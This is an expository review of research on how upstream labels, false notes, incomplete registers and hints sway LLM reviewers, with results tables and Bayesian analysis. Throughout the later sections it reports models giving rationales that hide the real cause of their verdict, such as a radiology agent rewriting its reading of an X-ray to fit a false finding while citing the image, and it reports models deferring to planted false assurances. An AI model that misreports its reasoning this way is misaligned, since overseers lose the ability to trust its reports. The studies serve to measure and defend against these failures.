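Earlier verdicts can also reach a model through the records of *other* cases. A refund desk might look up similar past requests and add them to the prompt, with the decision on each. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when those recorded decisions change.

One of the researchers wrote 310 requests under paraphrased versions of nine real policies, including Apple's warranty and the refund rules of the games shop Steam. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided each request four times without past cases in the prompt. The team kept the 65 requests that the model both approved and denied at least once, because these were close calls. Each prompt then included three past cases, all copies of the request with a few details changed.

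In one request, a customer wants a refund for a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, because an update removed the online mode the shop had advertised. Steam's policy guarantees refunds only for games played less than two hours and leaves other requests to discretion. Given no past cases, DeepSeek approved this request in one of six attempts. With three past cases marked "DENY", it approved none of six, and with the same three marked "APPROVE", it approved all six.

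The label effect was 41.7 points across all 65 requests. The underlying approval rates also show why the experimenter must change only the label.

| Facts of the past cases | Approval rate when marked "DENY" | Approval rate with no decision shown | Approval rate when marked "APPROVE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support approval | 5.6% | 33.1% | 44.1% |
| Support denial | 28.7% | 59.2% | 73.6% |

Changing the recorded decision from "DENY" to "APPROVE" raises approval by 38.5 points in the first row and 44.9 in the second, an average of 41.7. But the model was *less* likely to approve the new request when the facts of the past cases deserved approval, possibly because a request after three hours of play looks worse beside three from customers who had played for less than two. Replacing correctly decided denials with correctly decided approvals would have changed both the facts and the labels. Approval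 would then have risen only from 28.7 to 44.1 percent, and the effect of the labels would have looked less than half as large.

The result held for newer small models from other companies. On the same policies, the label effect was 33 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. On invented policies, it was 54 points for DeepSeek and 31 each for Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. When DeepSeek reasoned before answering, the effect on the invented policies fell from 55 to 38 points. But reasoning also cut DeepSeek's approval rate when it saw no past cases from 54 to 25 percent, so the "DENY" labels had less room to lower it.

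The labels had much less effect when the past cases resembled the request less closely. In a separate run, the effect was 43 points with near-copies of the same request and 9 points with near-copies of a different request under the same policy, though the smaller figure is uncertain and could be zero. The effect also depended on how close the decision was. With past cases based on other requests, the labels made no measurable difference to requests that DeepSeek always denied without them, but had a 13-point effect on those it sometimes approved. The effect should therefore be far smaller than 42 points in a pipeline with mostly clear cases.

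An upstream verdict is about the case under review, so it is closer to the near-copies than to the other requests. But a recorded decision on another case is a different kind of evidence from a score for this one, so these percentages do not apply directly to reviewers that read scores.

Yao and colleagues then tested a way to protect the model from wrong records. A second model decided each past case again from its facts, without seeing the recorded decision, and its answer replaced the record. Without this check, reversing a random quarter of the records shifted DeepSeek's decisions by 15.7 points towards the wrong labels it saw. The researchers had hoped the check would remove at least 70 percent of this shift. The four versions they tried removed an estimated 31 to 50 percent, and none of these reductions was clearly different from zero.

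The planned measure partly hid the benefit of checking because it also counted the influence of the checking model's own mistakes. In a later analysis, the researchers counted only the shift towards errors in the original records. That shift was 18.3 points without checking and between −2.0 and 5.9 points with it. When the wrong records were those the system was most likely to retrieve, checking cut the shift from 40.2 points to between 4.9 and 9.8.

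Checking can also change decisions when no records are wrong. In that case, 22 to 30 percent of decisions made after checking differed from an ordinary one. But 14.7 percent differed when the researchers repeated the ordinary call without checking, so the check accounted for at most about half of the disagreement. Only one of the four versions clearly exceeded this background rate.

Leaving out the recorded decisions worked about as well as checking them when the errors were random, with a shift of 2.9 points. It did worse when the errors were concentrated in the records the system retrieved most often, with a shift of 16.7 points.

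### How far a label should move a reviewer

A serious objection to treating every label effect as a fault is that a sensible judge takes a colleague's opinion into account. Kapetanovic and colleagues presented random prior scores to their models as the results of earlier evaluations, without saying that the scores were random. They accept the objection and claim only that the models' judgments were not independent, not that the models knowingly followed random numbers.

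The paper's own data show that ignoring an upstream label is not always best. Without any label, GPT-4.1 was right on 215 of the 441 messaging items, while the older Llama model had been right on 219. On the 100 items where only one of them was right, the Llama model was right on 52 and GPT-4.1 on 48. A reviewer given this record would have had no reason to prefer its own reading to the label.

Bayes' rule gives a better standard than zero. Suppose that good and bad cases are equally common, that the upstream label is right 70 percent of the time for each, that the two models' errors are unrelated, and that a false alarm and a missed case do equal harm. A "low risk" label multiplies the odds that a case is bad by 3/7. If the reviewer's own estimate of that probability is 60 percent, the label should lower it to 39 percent, and the reviewer should clear the case. An estimate of 80 percent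 should fall only to 63 percent, so the reviewer should still flag the case. The label should decide the verdict only when the reviewer's own estimate is between 30 and 70 percent.

The correct size of the label effect is the share of cases in that range. If the range contains a fifth of the cases, a perfect reviewer will show an effect of 20 percentage points. Another reviewer could show the same effect by abandoning confident, correct verdicts and keeping uncertain ones. Running the prompt without a label can distinguish the two reviewers, because it shows how sure each one was of each case before seeing a label.

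Some of the results are hard to defend by this standard. A genuine score of 1.0 indicates a much worse text than a score of 3.9, yet for one text GPT-4.1 responded to both in almost the same way. The prompt also described the text as a revision, so the prior score could have applied to an earlier version and been weak evidence about this one. The judges that Brown and colleagues tested could inspect the finished work, so they should have had less need for a second-hand opinion. Kawada and Kellis also found that models tend to give their own prior beliefs too little weight.

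A test that uses only wrong labels cannot distinguish good judgment from stubbornness, because a model that ignored every label would get a perfect result. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses four versions of each of 1,000 questions. One has no added context, and the others add a hint towards the right answer, a hint towards a wrong answer, or irrelevant text. GPT-5.5 answered 96.0 percent correctly without a hint, 98.5 percent with a correct hint and 86.1 percent with a misleading one.

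Those figures give a break-even point. A correct hint gained GPT-5.5 2.5 points and a misleading one cost it 9.9, so hints of this kind would help only if at least 80 percent of them were correct:

$$\frac{9.9}{9.9 + 2.5} \approx 0.80$$

For ByteDance's Seed 1.8, which gained 4.8 points and lost 36.6, the figure is 88 percent. The misleading hints were designed to be plausible, so an ordinary upstream model's mistakes might be easier to spot. But the calculation shows that the reviewer's own accuracy matters, because a model that is already right 96 percent of the time has little room to improve with correct labels, while wrong ones can make it much less accurate.

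Zero is still the right standard for labels that have no bearing on the question. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked judges to compare two summaries and varied whether the prompt attributed them to the correct systems, the wrong ones or none. They define a judge as *cue-invariant* if its verdict *r* on the texts *X* has the same probabilities whatever label *C* accompanies them:

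$$P(r \mid X, C) = P(r \mid X)$$

This demand is fair because who wrote a summary doesn't affect how good it is. But an upstream risk score usually contains information about the case, so for scores the demand is fair only if the pipeline counts the reviewer's verdict as a second opinion.

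## Assurances, alarms and silent records

A reviewer with a label effect of 15 points could be following alarms and ignoring assurances, or the reverse. Anyone using a reviewer to remove false alarms needs to know how far it follows alarms, and anyone using it to catch missed cases needs to know how far it follows assurances. Experiments on computer code and technical standards have measured the two tendencies separately.

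### True and false notes about the same code

Liu and Gao tested models that check C and C++ functions for security flaws. Each function came in two versions, one with a known vulnerability and one in which programmers had fixed it. The researchers wrote a program that lists a function's risky operations, such as reading from a position in memory, and notes which checks protect each operation and which are missing.

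They then made some of the notes false. Vulnerable versions got a *false assurance* that a missing check was present, and fixed versions got a *false alarm* that an existing check was missing. A model could refute either by reading the code. For example, one assurance was that line 12 made sure a number was not negative, when line 12 only returned an error code.

Liu and Gao compared these false notes with true notes about the same operations, so both kinds drew attention to the same places and differed only in whether they were true. The study covers 916 pairs of functions, eleven model configurations from four companies and 16,572 audits. The table shows results for the first four configurations.

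| Model | Vulnerable versions judged correctly, true notes → false assurance | Fixed versions judged correctly, true notes → false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| DeepSeek Flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| Qwen Plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

The results for V4 Pro come from fewer than 30 functions of each kind. False assurances significantly lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities in four of seven models tested later, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and they sometimes raised it. A model told that a check was missing often looked for it, found it and cleared the function.

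Giving two of the DeepSeek configurations every true note raised their accuracy by only about 2 points over giving them no notes, and that difference could be due to chance.

### Measuring the two directions

A model that calls nearly everything vulnerable will still catch most vulnerabilities after a false assurance, so it can look immune to them. To compare the two kinds of false note more fairly, Liu and Gao measure how far each one moves verdicts towards its own claim:

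$$\Delta_{\text{assurance}} = P(\text{safe} \mid \text{false assurance}) - P(\text{safe} \mid \text{true notes})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{alarm}} = P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{false alarm}) - P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{true notes})$$

$$A = \Delta_{\text{assurance}} - \Delta_{\text{alarm}}$$

The first shift uses only vulnerable versions and the second only fixed ones. A negative shift means the false note backfired. The asymmetry *A* is zero if the model follows both kinds of note equally, as it would if notes only made it more or less willing to flag code.

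DeepSeek Flash has an asymmetry of about +0.14, because its assurance shift is about −0.04 and its alarm shift is about −0.18. False assurances did not lower its detection rate, so that figure alone does not show that the direction of a note affects the model. Here the whole asymmetry comes from alarms backfiring, so a positive *A* does not prove that a model believed the assurances.

The measure also can't fully correct for a model's tendency to favor one verdict. Only one verdict is right for each version, so each shift nearly equals the loss in accuracy. Kimi K2.6 flagged 79 percent of functions when given true notes, and its verdicts hardly changed with either kind of false note.

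Liu and Gao devised the measure after seeing results from the first four configurations, so they wrote down a prediction and tested it on seven new models. False assurances moved those models' verdicts 11 points towards "safe" on average, and false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The mean asymmetry, calculated from unrounded figures, was +0.16, with a 95 percent confidence interval from +0.10 to +0.24. It was positive for six of the seven models. They kept the plan in their own files until they had collected the data, so nobody else can confirm when it was written.

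Bare labels do not produce the same pattern. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, some prompts stated only that an automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". The "vulnerable" label had a larger effect than the "safe" label on DeepSeek and Claude, while the reverse was true for the Qwen and Llama models. GPT-5.2's detection rate was 9 points *lower* with the "vulnerable" label than with no label. The pattern likely differs in part because a bare "vulnerable" label doesn't point the model to a specific operation to check.

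### Why models question alarms more often

The models' written answers suggest a cause. After a false alarm, a model would typically go to the operation, quote the check and call the note a false positive. After a false assurance, it more often repeated the note as fact and moved on. DeepSeek Chat disputed 80 percent of the false alarms and 28 percent of the false assurances. Liu and Gao propose that an alarm leads the model to search for the missing check, while an assurance gives it nothing to search for. Qwen Plus was an exception, but its results are consistent with this explanation. It disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms, and the false assurances barely reduced its accuracy on these functions.

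False assurances may also be harder to refute than false alarms. A model can refute an alarm by finding one check, but to refute an assurance it has to establish that no such check exists. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models of the time were poor at noticing deletions from a text, and much better when placeholders marked the gaps.

Liu and Gao tested this by asking DeepSeek Chat to check each note in a separate call. It refuted 76 percent of the false assurances and 79 percent of the false alarms, so it could usually identify false notes when asked to check them. Difficulty still seems to explain part of the gap. Among the 57 pairs that had both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false claim about the fixed version in 48 pairs, but every false claim about the vulnerable version in only 36. It also rejected many alarms that were true. It rejected 45 percent of the true notes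 about missing checks, but only 2 percent of the true notes about existing ones.

### Checking the notes before the audit

Liu and Gao first tried to reduce deference by changing the prompt. The best of four changes presented each assurance as a claim to verify, which raised DeepSeek Chat's accuracy under false assurances from 64 to 82 percent. On new functions, the same change raised accuracy only from 38 to 45 percent, which could have been chance. Liu and Gao had picked the best change using the same functions on which they measured the first gain, which tends to exaggerate the benefit.

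None of the other three changes helped as much. Telling the model to quote the code before relying on a note produced a smaller gain that could also be due to chance. Printing the source line beside each note had no effect, even though the line contradicted the false notes. Removing all assurances didn't help either, and it lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true.

A separate checking step worked better. One call receives the code and the notes, and marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear. A second call then audits the function using the confirmed claims and a list of the refuted ones. On 300 new pairs, this raised DeepSeek Chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54 to 66 percent, without lowering it when the notes were true. Qwen Plus improved from 78 to 84 percent, which could be chance.

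In earlier trials, deleting the refuted notes helped only about half as much as showing them with a statement that the code contradicted them. Making the model commit to a verdict before it saw any notes improved its results against false assurances by just 5 points. The checking step doubles the number of calls.

The new pairs changed which models appeared to defer. Qwen Plus, which had seemed immune, lost 11 points to false assurances, while DeepSeek Chat lost 6, a drop that could be chance. Each model lost 8 points when its results were pooled across all the functions it had reviewed. One good result on a few dozen cases therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer resists false assurances.

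### A record with a missing entry

A reviewer can receive a misleading all-clear even if nobody wrote anything false. If a register of replaced documents lacks an entry, the replaced document looks current. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tested this with internet standards, whose publisher keeps an official index of replacements. (The same paper's results for Qwen2.5 14B, mentioned near the start, come from a side study of Indian solar regulations whose answer key failed the researchers' own quality checks.)

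Each LLM judge reviewed an answer about which document specified a topic on a given date. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of an older and a newer document, but no statement that one had replaced the other. For example, one standard on mobile networks appeared in July 2011, and its replacement appeared a month later with the same title and abstract. A careful reader could work out that an answer citing the older one for 2026 is wrong.

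The researchers took 48 such replacements and removed 24 of them from the register. They credited a judge with catching a wrong answer only if it gave the right reason, that the cited document had been replaced.

They also included three kinds of correct answer, to expose judges that catch errors for bad reasons:

- Some answers cited the new document.
- Some cited the old document for a date before its replacement, which catches out a judge that objects to every old citation. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 wrong answers but also rejected 43 of 48 of these correct ones.
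- The *decoys* cited an older document that a newer one had updated but not replaced, which catches out a judge that objects whenever something newer exists.

The baseline was a simple program that looked up each cited document in the register. With the full register, the program caught all 48 errors and the judges caught 47 or 48. This result reveals little about the judges, because they could have copied the register. With half the entries missing, the program caught none of the 24 affected errors, so a judge that caught any of them must have used the texts.

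Each cell in the table shows how many of those 24 errors the judge caught, then how many of the 48 decoys it wrongly rejected.

| Judge | Texts alone | Register: "in force" | Register: "no replacement recorded" | "In force", labelled an unverified note | "In force", with a warning that entries are missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 / 6 | 1 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 18 / 4 | 22 / 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 / 8 | 9 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 24 / 10 | 23 / 8 |
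| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 / 9 | 9 / 4 | 11 / 5 | 17 / 9 | 17 / 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 5 / 1 |

With the incomplete register, Gemini did barely better than the lookup program. The literally true wording "no replacement recorded" restored few of the lost catches. All four judges also lost catches when the researchers removed a second random set of entries, although half of those entries were also in the first set.

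The judges made no comment in most of the misses. When the researchers gave them a way to report that the register conflicted with the texts, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 errors, and the others used it for three or fewer. Gemini had therefore left some conflicts unmentioned because the original reply form had no place to report them.

The warnings restored the false alarms along with the catches because the judges went back to the texts but read them no better than before. The judges seem to have inferred replacement partly from resemblance, since every decoy they rejected on the texts alone had nearly the same title as the newer document. A judge weighing both sources could have had reason to reject more decoys after a warning, because it can't know which register entries are right and the warning makes every "in force" line weaker evidence. The paper argues that such a judge would have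 had no reason to do so, because the register was right about all the decoys.

Bayes' rule shows how much weight the line deserved. From the texts alone, Gemini caught 43 of all 48 replacements and rejected 6 of 48 decoys, so it was about 7.2 times as likely to report a replacement when there was one. If the register contains a share *c* of all replacements, an "in force" line appears for every decoy but only for a share 1 − *c* of replaced documents. Starting from even odds, the odds of a replacement after both pieces of evidence are

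$$7.2 \times (1 - c)$$

With half the register's entries missing, the odds that Gemini's finding was correct are 3.6 to 1, or 78 percent, so Gemini should have kept it. If the register were 95 percent complete, the probability would be only 26 percent, and Gemini should have followed the register. The break-even point is about 86 percent completeness. Deferring would therefore have been reasonable with a nearly complete register, and without the warning Gemini could not have detected that half of this one's entries were missing.

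### What a missing entry means

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gives an example of a software service whose record shows that it passed its tests but doesn't mention approval for release. If the record lists every approval, the service hasn't been approved, but if the record is incomplete, nobody can tell from it whether the service was approved.

Models make mistakes with both partial and complete lists. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, asked three small models about items missing from a list. When the description of the source only implied that the list was partial, the models correctly answered "unknown" at most 28 percent of the time. When it implied that the list was complete, they correctly answered "no" at least 82 percent of the time.

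Belardinelli and colleagues instead told their models which kinds of entry were complete. When a missing entry therefore meant "no", Mistral Medium 3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still gave that answer only 57 and 62 percent of the time, respectively, and often answered "unknown". Llama 4 Maverick got almost all of these cases right.

Instructions often reduced one kind of error but increased the other. In the experiment by Min and colleagues, telling a Qwen model to check its own answer cut its unjustified "no" answers from 27 to 9 percent but raised its unjustified "unknown" answers from 13 to 42 percent. Where software already has a record of what a register covers, it can apply the rule for missing entries itself instead of leaving this to the reviewer.

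### Reviewers that clear false alarms

A reviewer meant to reduce false alarms receives only cases that the upstream model has flagged. Liu and Gao's results suggest that it will examine specific alarms fairly critically, so dismissing true alarms is a greater danger than deferring to false ones. The search that lets a model refute a false alarm can also turn up an inadequate check that looks sufficient, and the model may then dismiss a true alarm.

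*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in an Android driver that an earlier language-model filter and human reviewers both missed. The code rejects any number above 16 before using it as a limit, so a warning about overrunning a list of 16 items looks false. But a large negative number passes the check and can become 17 when the program shortens it from 64 to 32 bits.

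As Li and colleagues point out, one harmful run is enough to confirm a bug, but dismissing a warning means claiming that no run could cause harm. They tested 200 warnings, of which 40 were about confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. Methods that let GPT-5.5 decide dismissed 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs. In the researchers' own system, the model only writes a small program that isolates the relevant code, and a conventional analyser then makes the decision by considering every possible input. This system dismissed none of the bugs and removed 78 to 102 of the false alarms, depending on the model. The methods that let GPT-5.5 decide were still 2 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate overall, because they removed more false alarms.

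*Sifting the Noise* (2026) found a similar drawback. On a standard benchmark, its best agent cut the share of harmless test cases flagged from 98.3 to 6.3 percent. On a small sample of alarms from real Java projects, the same agent wrongly dismissed about a quarter of the 19 true ones. Teams should test this kind of reviewer on true alarms as well as false ones. They should also check assurances in the evidence, such as a note that a value is always within bounds, because a false assurance can lead the reviewer to dismiss a true alarm.

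### Reviewers that look for missed cases

A reviewer meant to catch misses receives a low score, a clean scan or no entry at all instead of an alarm, and deferring to it defeats the purpose of the review. In the queue of 10,000 cases used earlier, the upstream model failed to flag 20 bad ones. A reviewer that could recognise 75 percent of these from the evidence would find 15. If a "low risk" label lowered its detection rate by 19 percentage points, the largest drop that Liu and Gao measured, it would find 11. If it deferred as heavily as Gemini did to the incomplete register, it would probably find one or none. Skitka's students made the same omission error. A reviewer designed to rule only on allegations raised by others would find none of the 20.

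Ignoring the all-clear can also lead to false alarms. The same queue contains 9,310 good cases that the upstream model did not flag. A reviewer that wrongly flagged 2 percent of them would raise 186 false alarms to find the 15 bad cases. The all-clear is useful evidence against those alarms, and the pipeline can still use it after the reviewer has given its own verdict.

Reporting a single number for the effect of labels would hide most of this. To test a reviewer that looks for misses, a team should measure how much a "low risk" label lowers detection among bad cases, compared with no label. For a reviewer that clears alarms, the more important figure is the share of true alarms it dismisses.

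## Explanations written to fit an inherited verdict

A reviewer usually has to give reasons for its verdict, even when it took that verdict from the upstream model. A *justification* is a set of reasons written for a verdict that something else, such as an upstream label, has already decided. Suppose money passes through three wallets in an hour. A reviewer that has seen the label "high risk" might write that criminals often move money quickly to hide its origin. If the label had been "low risk", it might have written that exchanges routinely move money this way. Both statements are true, but the label would have decided the verdict in either case.

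A justification written to fit a label can look exactly like a sound argument that happens to agree with it. The difference appears only when the label changes. A reviewer with an independent argument will keep it and disagree with the new label, while one that was justifying the old label will find reasons for the new one.

A reviewer can also defer without justifying the verdict, by writing that it can't interpret the features and is upholding the flag because the score is 0.83. That would add no second opinion, but it would accurately describe the decision. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call such an account *faithful*. The answer must depend on the stated reasons, and the explanation must include every important cause. They also ask for valid reasoning, though less strictly, because a model can accurately describe bad reasoning. A justification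 written to fit an inherited verdict fails this standard because the verdict depends on the upstream label instead of the stated reasons, and usually also because it doesn't mention the label.

### Why a good rationale looks like evidence of review

The argument for trusting a fluent rationale has three premises: a reviewer could not write specific reasons without judging the case, its stated reasons decided the verdict, and it would say so if it had relied on the upstream verdict. Many researchers accept something like this. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on *chain-of-thought*, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. GPT-4o classified 21.7 percent of them as depending on that text being a true record of how the model reached its answer.

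Specific reasons show that the reviewer processed the case, but not that it would have reached the same verdict without the label. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, which discusses models that explain people's decisions, Wang (2026) suggests comparing the original explanation with reasons from a narrator who is given the outcome. The same comparison works for AI reviewers. If the narrator's reasons are as good as the original explanation, the quality of that explanation is no evidence that it describes how the decision was made.

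People can also explain choices they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and explain their choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page showed the rejected response, labelled as the one they had selected. Participants noticed only 9 percent of these swaps. When they missed a swap, their explanations were as long as explanations of real choices and took as long to write. One participant chose a response about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other one as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

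Wu also told 15 LLM judges that they had preferred the response they had just rejected. Nine of them almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false statement in 4 to 33 percent of trials. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 called one response "unhelpful and repetitive". When told it had preferred that response, it described the same text as "focused, clear, and relevant".

Some judges resisted mainly because their earlier reasons were still in the prompt. When the judges had given a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent, though six of the 15 models still objected almost every time. A reviewer that sees the upstream verdict first has no earlier reasons of its own to help it resist.

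### A radiology agent that changed its answer

Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, recorded how an agent interpreted a medical image before and after receiving a false finding. They tested four Claude models on 20 yes-or-no questions from VQA-RAD, a public collection of radiology images. The agent first looked at the image and submitted an answer, a confidence level and a one-sentence rationale.

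The researchers then kept that first answer in the conversation and introduced a finding that contradicted the truth. In one version, the agent could call an image-analysis tool, which returned the false finding as structured data. In the other, the same finding arrived in the user's message as a quotation from a radiologist. The agent then answered again. The *commission-error rate* is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong:

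$$\text{CER} = P(\text{second answer wrong} \mid \text{first answer right, finding false})$$

| Model | Correct first answers | Became wrong after the tool's finding | Became wrong after the radiologist's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 (83.3%) | 16 (88.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 (42.9%) | 12 (85.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 (20.0%) | 13 (86.7%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 (7.7%) | 10 (76.9%) |

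Opus 5, the strongest model by Anthropic's ranking, gave up 1 of its 13 correct answers because of the tool and 10 of the 13 because of the radiologist. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even in such a small sample. No model changed its answer because of the tool on a case where it kept its answer despite the radiologist.

Better image reading does not explain why the stronger models resisted the tool. Without help, Haiku 4.5 had the highest accuracy, 90 percent, and Opus 5 the lowest, 72 percent. Part of Sonnet 5's apparent resistance came from not calling the tool. It called the tool in only 8 of its 15 cases, and its error rate was 37.5 percent in those 8, compared with 20 percent across all 15.

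Roy and colleagues had planned to use 251 cases but stopped at 20, which is too few to estimate any single rate reliably. All four models also come from one company. Giving way to a radiologist may have been sensible, since a model that is right 72 percent of the time should usually defer to a more accurate specialist. How the agents explained the change matters more for the value of a written rationale.

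### Reasons that contradict the first reading

The agents almost never mentioned that the finding conflicted with what they had seen. Roy and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to label the rationales, and sorted the wrong revisions into eleven groups by model and condition. No rationale in ten of the groups mentioned a disagreement, and 2 of 13 did in the eleventh. In each group, 67 to 100 percent of the rationales cited the image as the basis for the new, wrong answer. When Haiku 4.5 followed the false tool result, it didn't mention the tool in 40 percent of its rationales.

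Opus 5 reversed its description of one chest X-ray after it was given the radiologist's false finding. It had first written that both halves of the diaphragm had their normal dome shape and that "there is no flattening to suggest hyperinflation". It then reported "hyperexpanded lungs with loss of the normal diaphragmatic dome contour" and added that this agreed with the radiologist, presenting the source of its new answer as independent support. Anyone who read only the second explanation would have no reason to suspect that the model had changed its answer.

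The fingerprint examiner Green made a similar mistake, but he could have misread the Madrid print after seeing Mayfield's. A model might instead write a new description while keeping the old one internally. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined agents that gave in to a unanimous majority. In three of the four models tested, some of these agents still represented the fact behind their original answer internally, although they no longer stated it. Strengthening that representation restored the original answer only in the Qwen models, so it isn't clear how much the fact still mattered in the others.

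The answer form may have encouraged the omissions, because it had room for only one sentence and no question about disagreements. Roy and colleagues deliberately left that question out because it might have changed the answers. In the experiment with the incomplete register of internet standards, having a place to report conflicts helped Gemini much more than it helped the other judges. Telling the medical agents to verify automated findings against the image did not make them more open about conflicts. It lowered Haiku 4.5's error rate from 83 to 50 percent, but the remaining wrong rationales all cited the image and never mentioned a conflict.

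Sometimes an agent leaves no rationale. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents conflicting information from two sources and recorded 1,383 runs. The agents described the conflict in 5.1 percent of runs, stopped to ask in 5.9 percent and disclosed nothing in 89 percent. Most of them had acted by calling a tool, and in 98.8 percent of those runs they wrote no accompanying text.

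### Was it the radiologist or the message?

The medical experiment can't show that the radiologist's authority caused the difference, because the two findings were also delivered differently. The agent requested the machine's finding and received it as structured data, while the radiologist's finding arrived unrequested, as prose in the user's message. Roy and colleagues would also need to put a machine's finding in the user's message and a radiologist's finding in a tool result to separate the effect of the source from the effect of the delivery.

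In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added a false claim to general-knowledge questions that four models, including Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, could answer correctly. They varied the claim's source and delivery separately. The models followed the claim more often when it came from a source that seemed credible than when it was just the user's belief. A result from a lookup tool was especially persuasive, and for most models it was nearly as persuasive when a user reported that the tool had returned it. Hiding the answer from the user made little difference, which suggests that the models weren't simply trying to please.

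Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, found no advantage for tool results over an equally prominent text record. Opus 5 had to name an item's colour code, and the only information about it was false. The model gave the false code in 57 of 60 trials when a tool supplied it and in all 60 when it appeared as text. The model had no image or other evidence to check, so this shows less about its ability to resist a false finding.

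These results make it unlikely that Opus 5 distrusts tools in general. It may have trusted a lookup tool for a fact, but not an image-analysis tool to interpret a picture it could see itself. It may have found a radiologist's reading more credible than the tool's. However, the experiments used different tasks, and neither includes the two combinations missing from the medical experiment.

### Earlier evidence of missing reasons

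Well before researchers tested agents with false medical findings, they had found that models could give explanations that left out the real cause of an answer. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues rearranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The models never mentioned the position in their explanations and instead argued for the option they had picked.

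In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length by putting a suggested answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the suggestion in about 25 percent of the cases where it did so, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 percent.

Barez and colleagues also report an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that used the value 0.8 and ended at 4. Lindsey and colleagues traced the model's internal steps and found that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. Someone who read only the written calculation would have thought the model used it to find the answer.

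When a model doesn't mention a hint, its written reasons may still have contributed to its answer. It might have good reasons for two answers and use the hint only to choose between them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and Barez and colleagues accept that tests based on unmentioned hints can overstate the problem. But leaving out the upstream label is still serious for a reviewer, even if its other reasons are real, because the reader needs to know whether the verdict is a second opinion.

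### How often newer models mention an influence

A model may mention an influence in its private reasoning but not in the answer that people read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 answers in which 12 open-weight models had chosen the option suggested by a misleading hint.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
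| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A pipeline that stores only the final rationale would therefore lose most of these mentions. The models mentioned the hint in both places most often when it was a professor's opinion, at 59 percent of the time. Young detected mentions by searching for keywords, some as common as "source" and "pattern", so the counts probably include accidental matches and miss some paraphrases.

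Whether a model discloses a cue's influence also depends on how the cue reaches it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, putting identical text in either the user's message or a tool result. When an answer followed the preference, every model was 8 to 77 percentage points less likely to have stated in its reasoning that it was tailoring the answer if the text came from a tool. The study tested preferences rather than verdicts, but upstream scores often reach reviewers through tools too.

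When Gema and colleagues told models to attribute information to its source, the gap between how open the models were about cues in tool results and in user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about cues in user messages.

Questioning a model afterwards produces more admissions, but not all of them are reliable. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) put misleading hints in questions for 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models mentioned the hint without prompting in 20.7 percent of trials, a figure that also counts trials in which they ignored it. When asked directly, they reported noticing it 99.4 percent of the time, but the question itself suggested that there might be a hint. In a separate test, models told to look for hints reported one in 68.2 percent of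 trials that contained none.

Such answers may still carry some information. In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), researchers asked models whether an answer had come from a document or from their own knowledge. The replies depended partly on an internal trace left by the answering process, not just on whether a document was present. That trace might record that the document was available rather than that the model used it. A pipeline faces the same uncertainty about whether a reviewer used an upstream label or only had access to it.

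### Changing the labels and comparing the reasons

Tapwal and colleagues extended the label-flip test from verdicts to explanations. They apply cue-invariance, their condition for verdicts, to any measurable property *φ* of an explanation *e*, such as how closely its wording fits a label:

$$E[\phi(e) \mid X, C] = E[\phi(e) \mid X]$$

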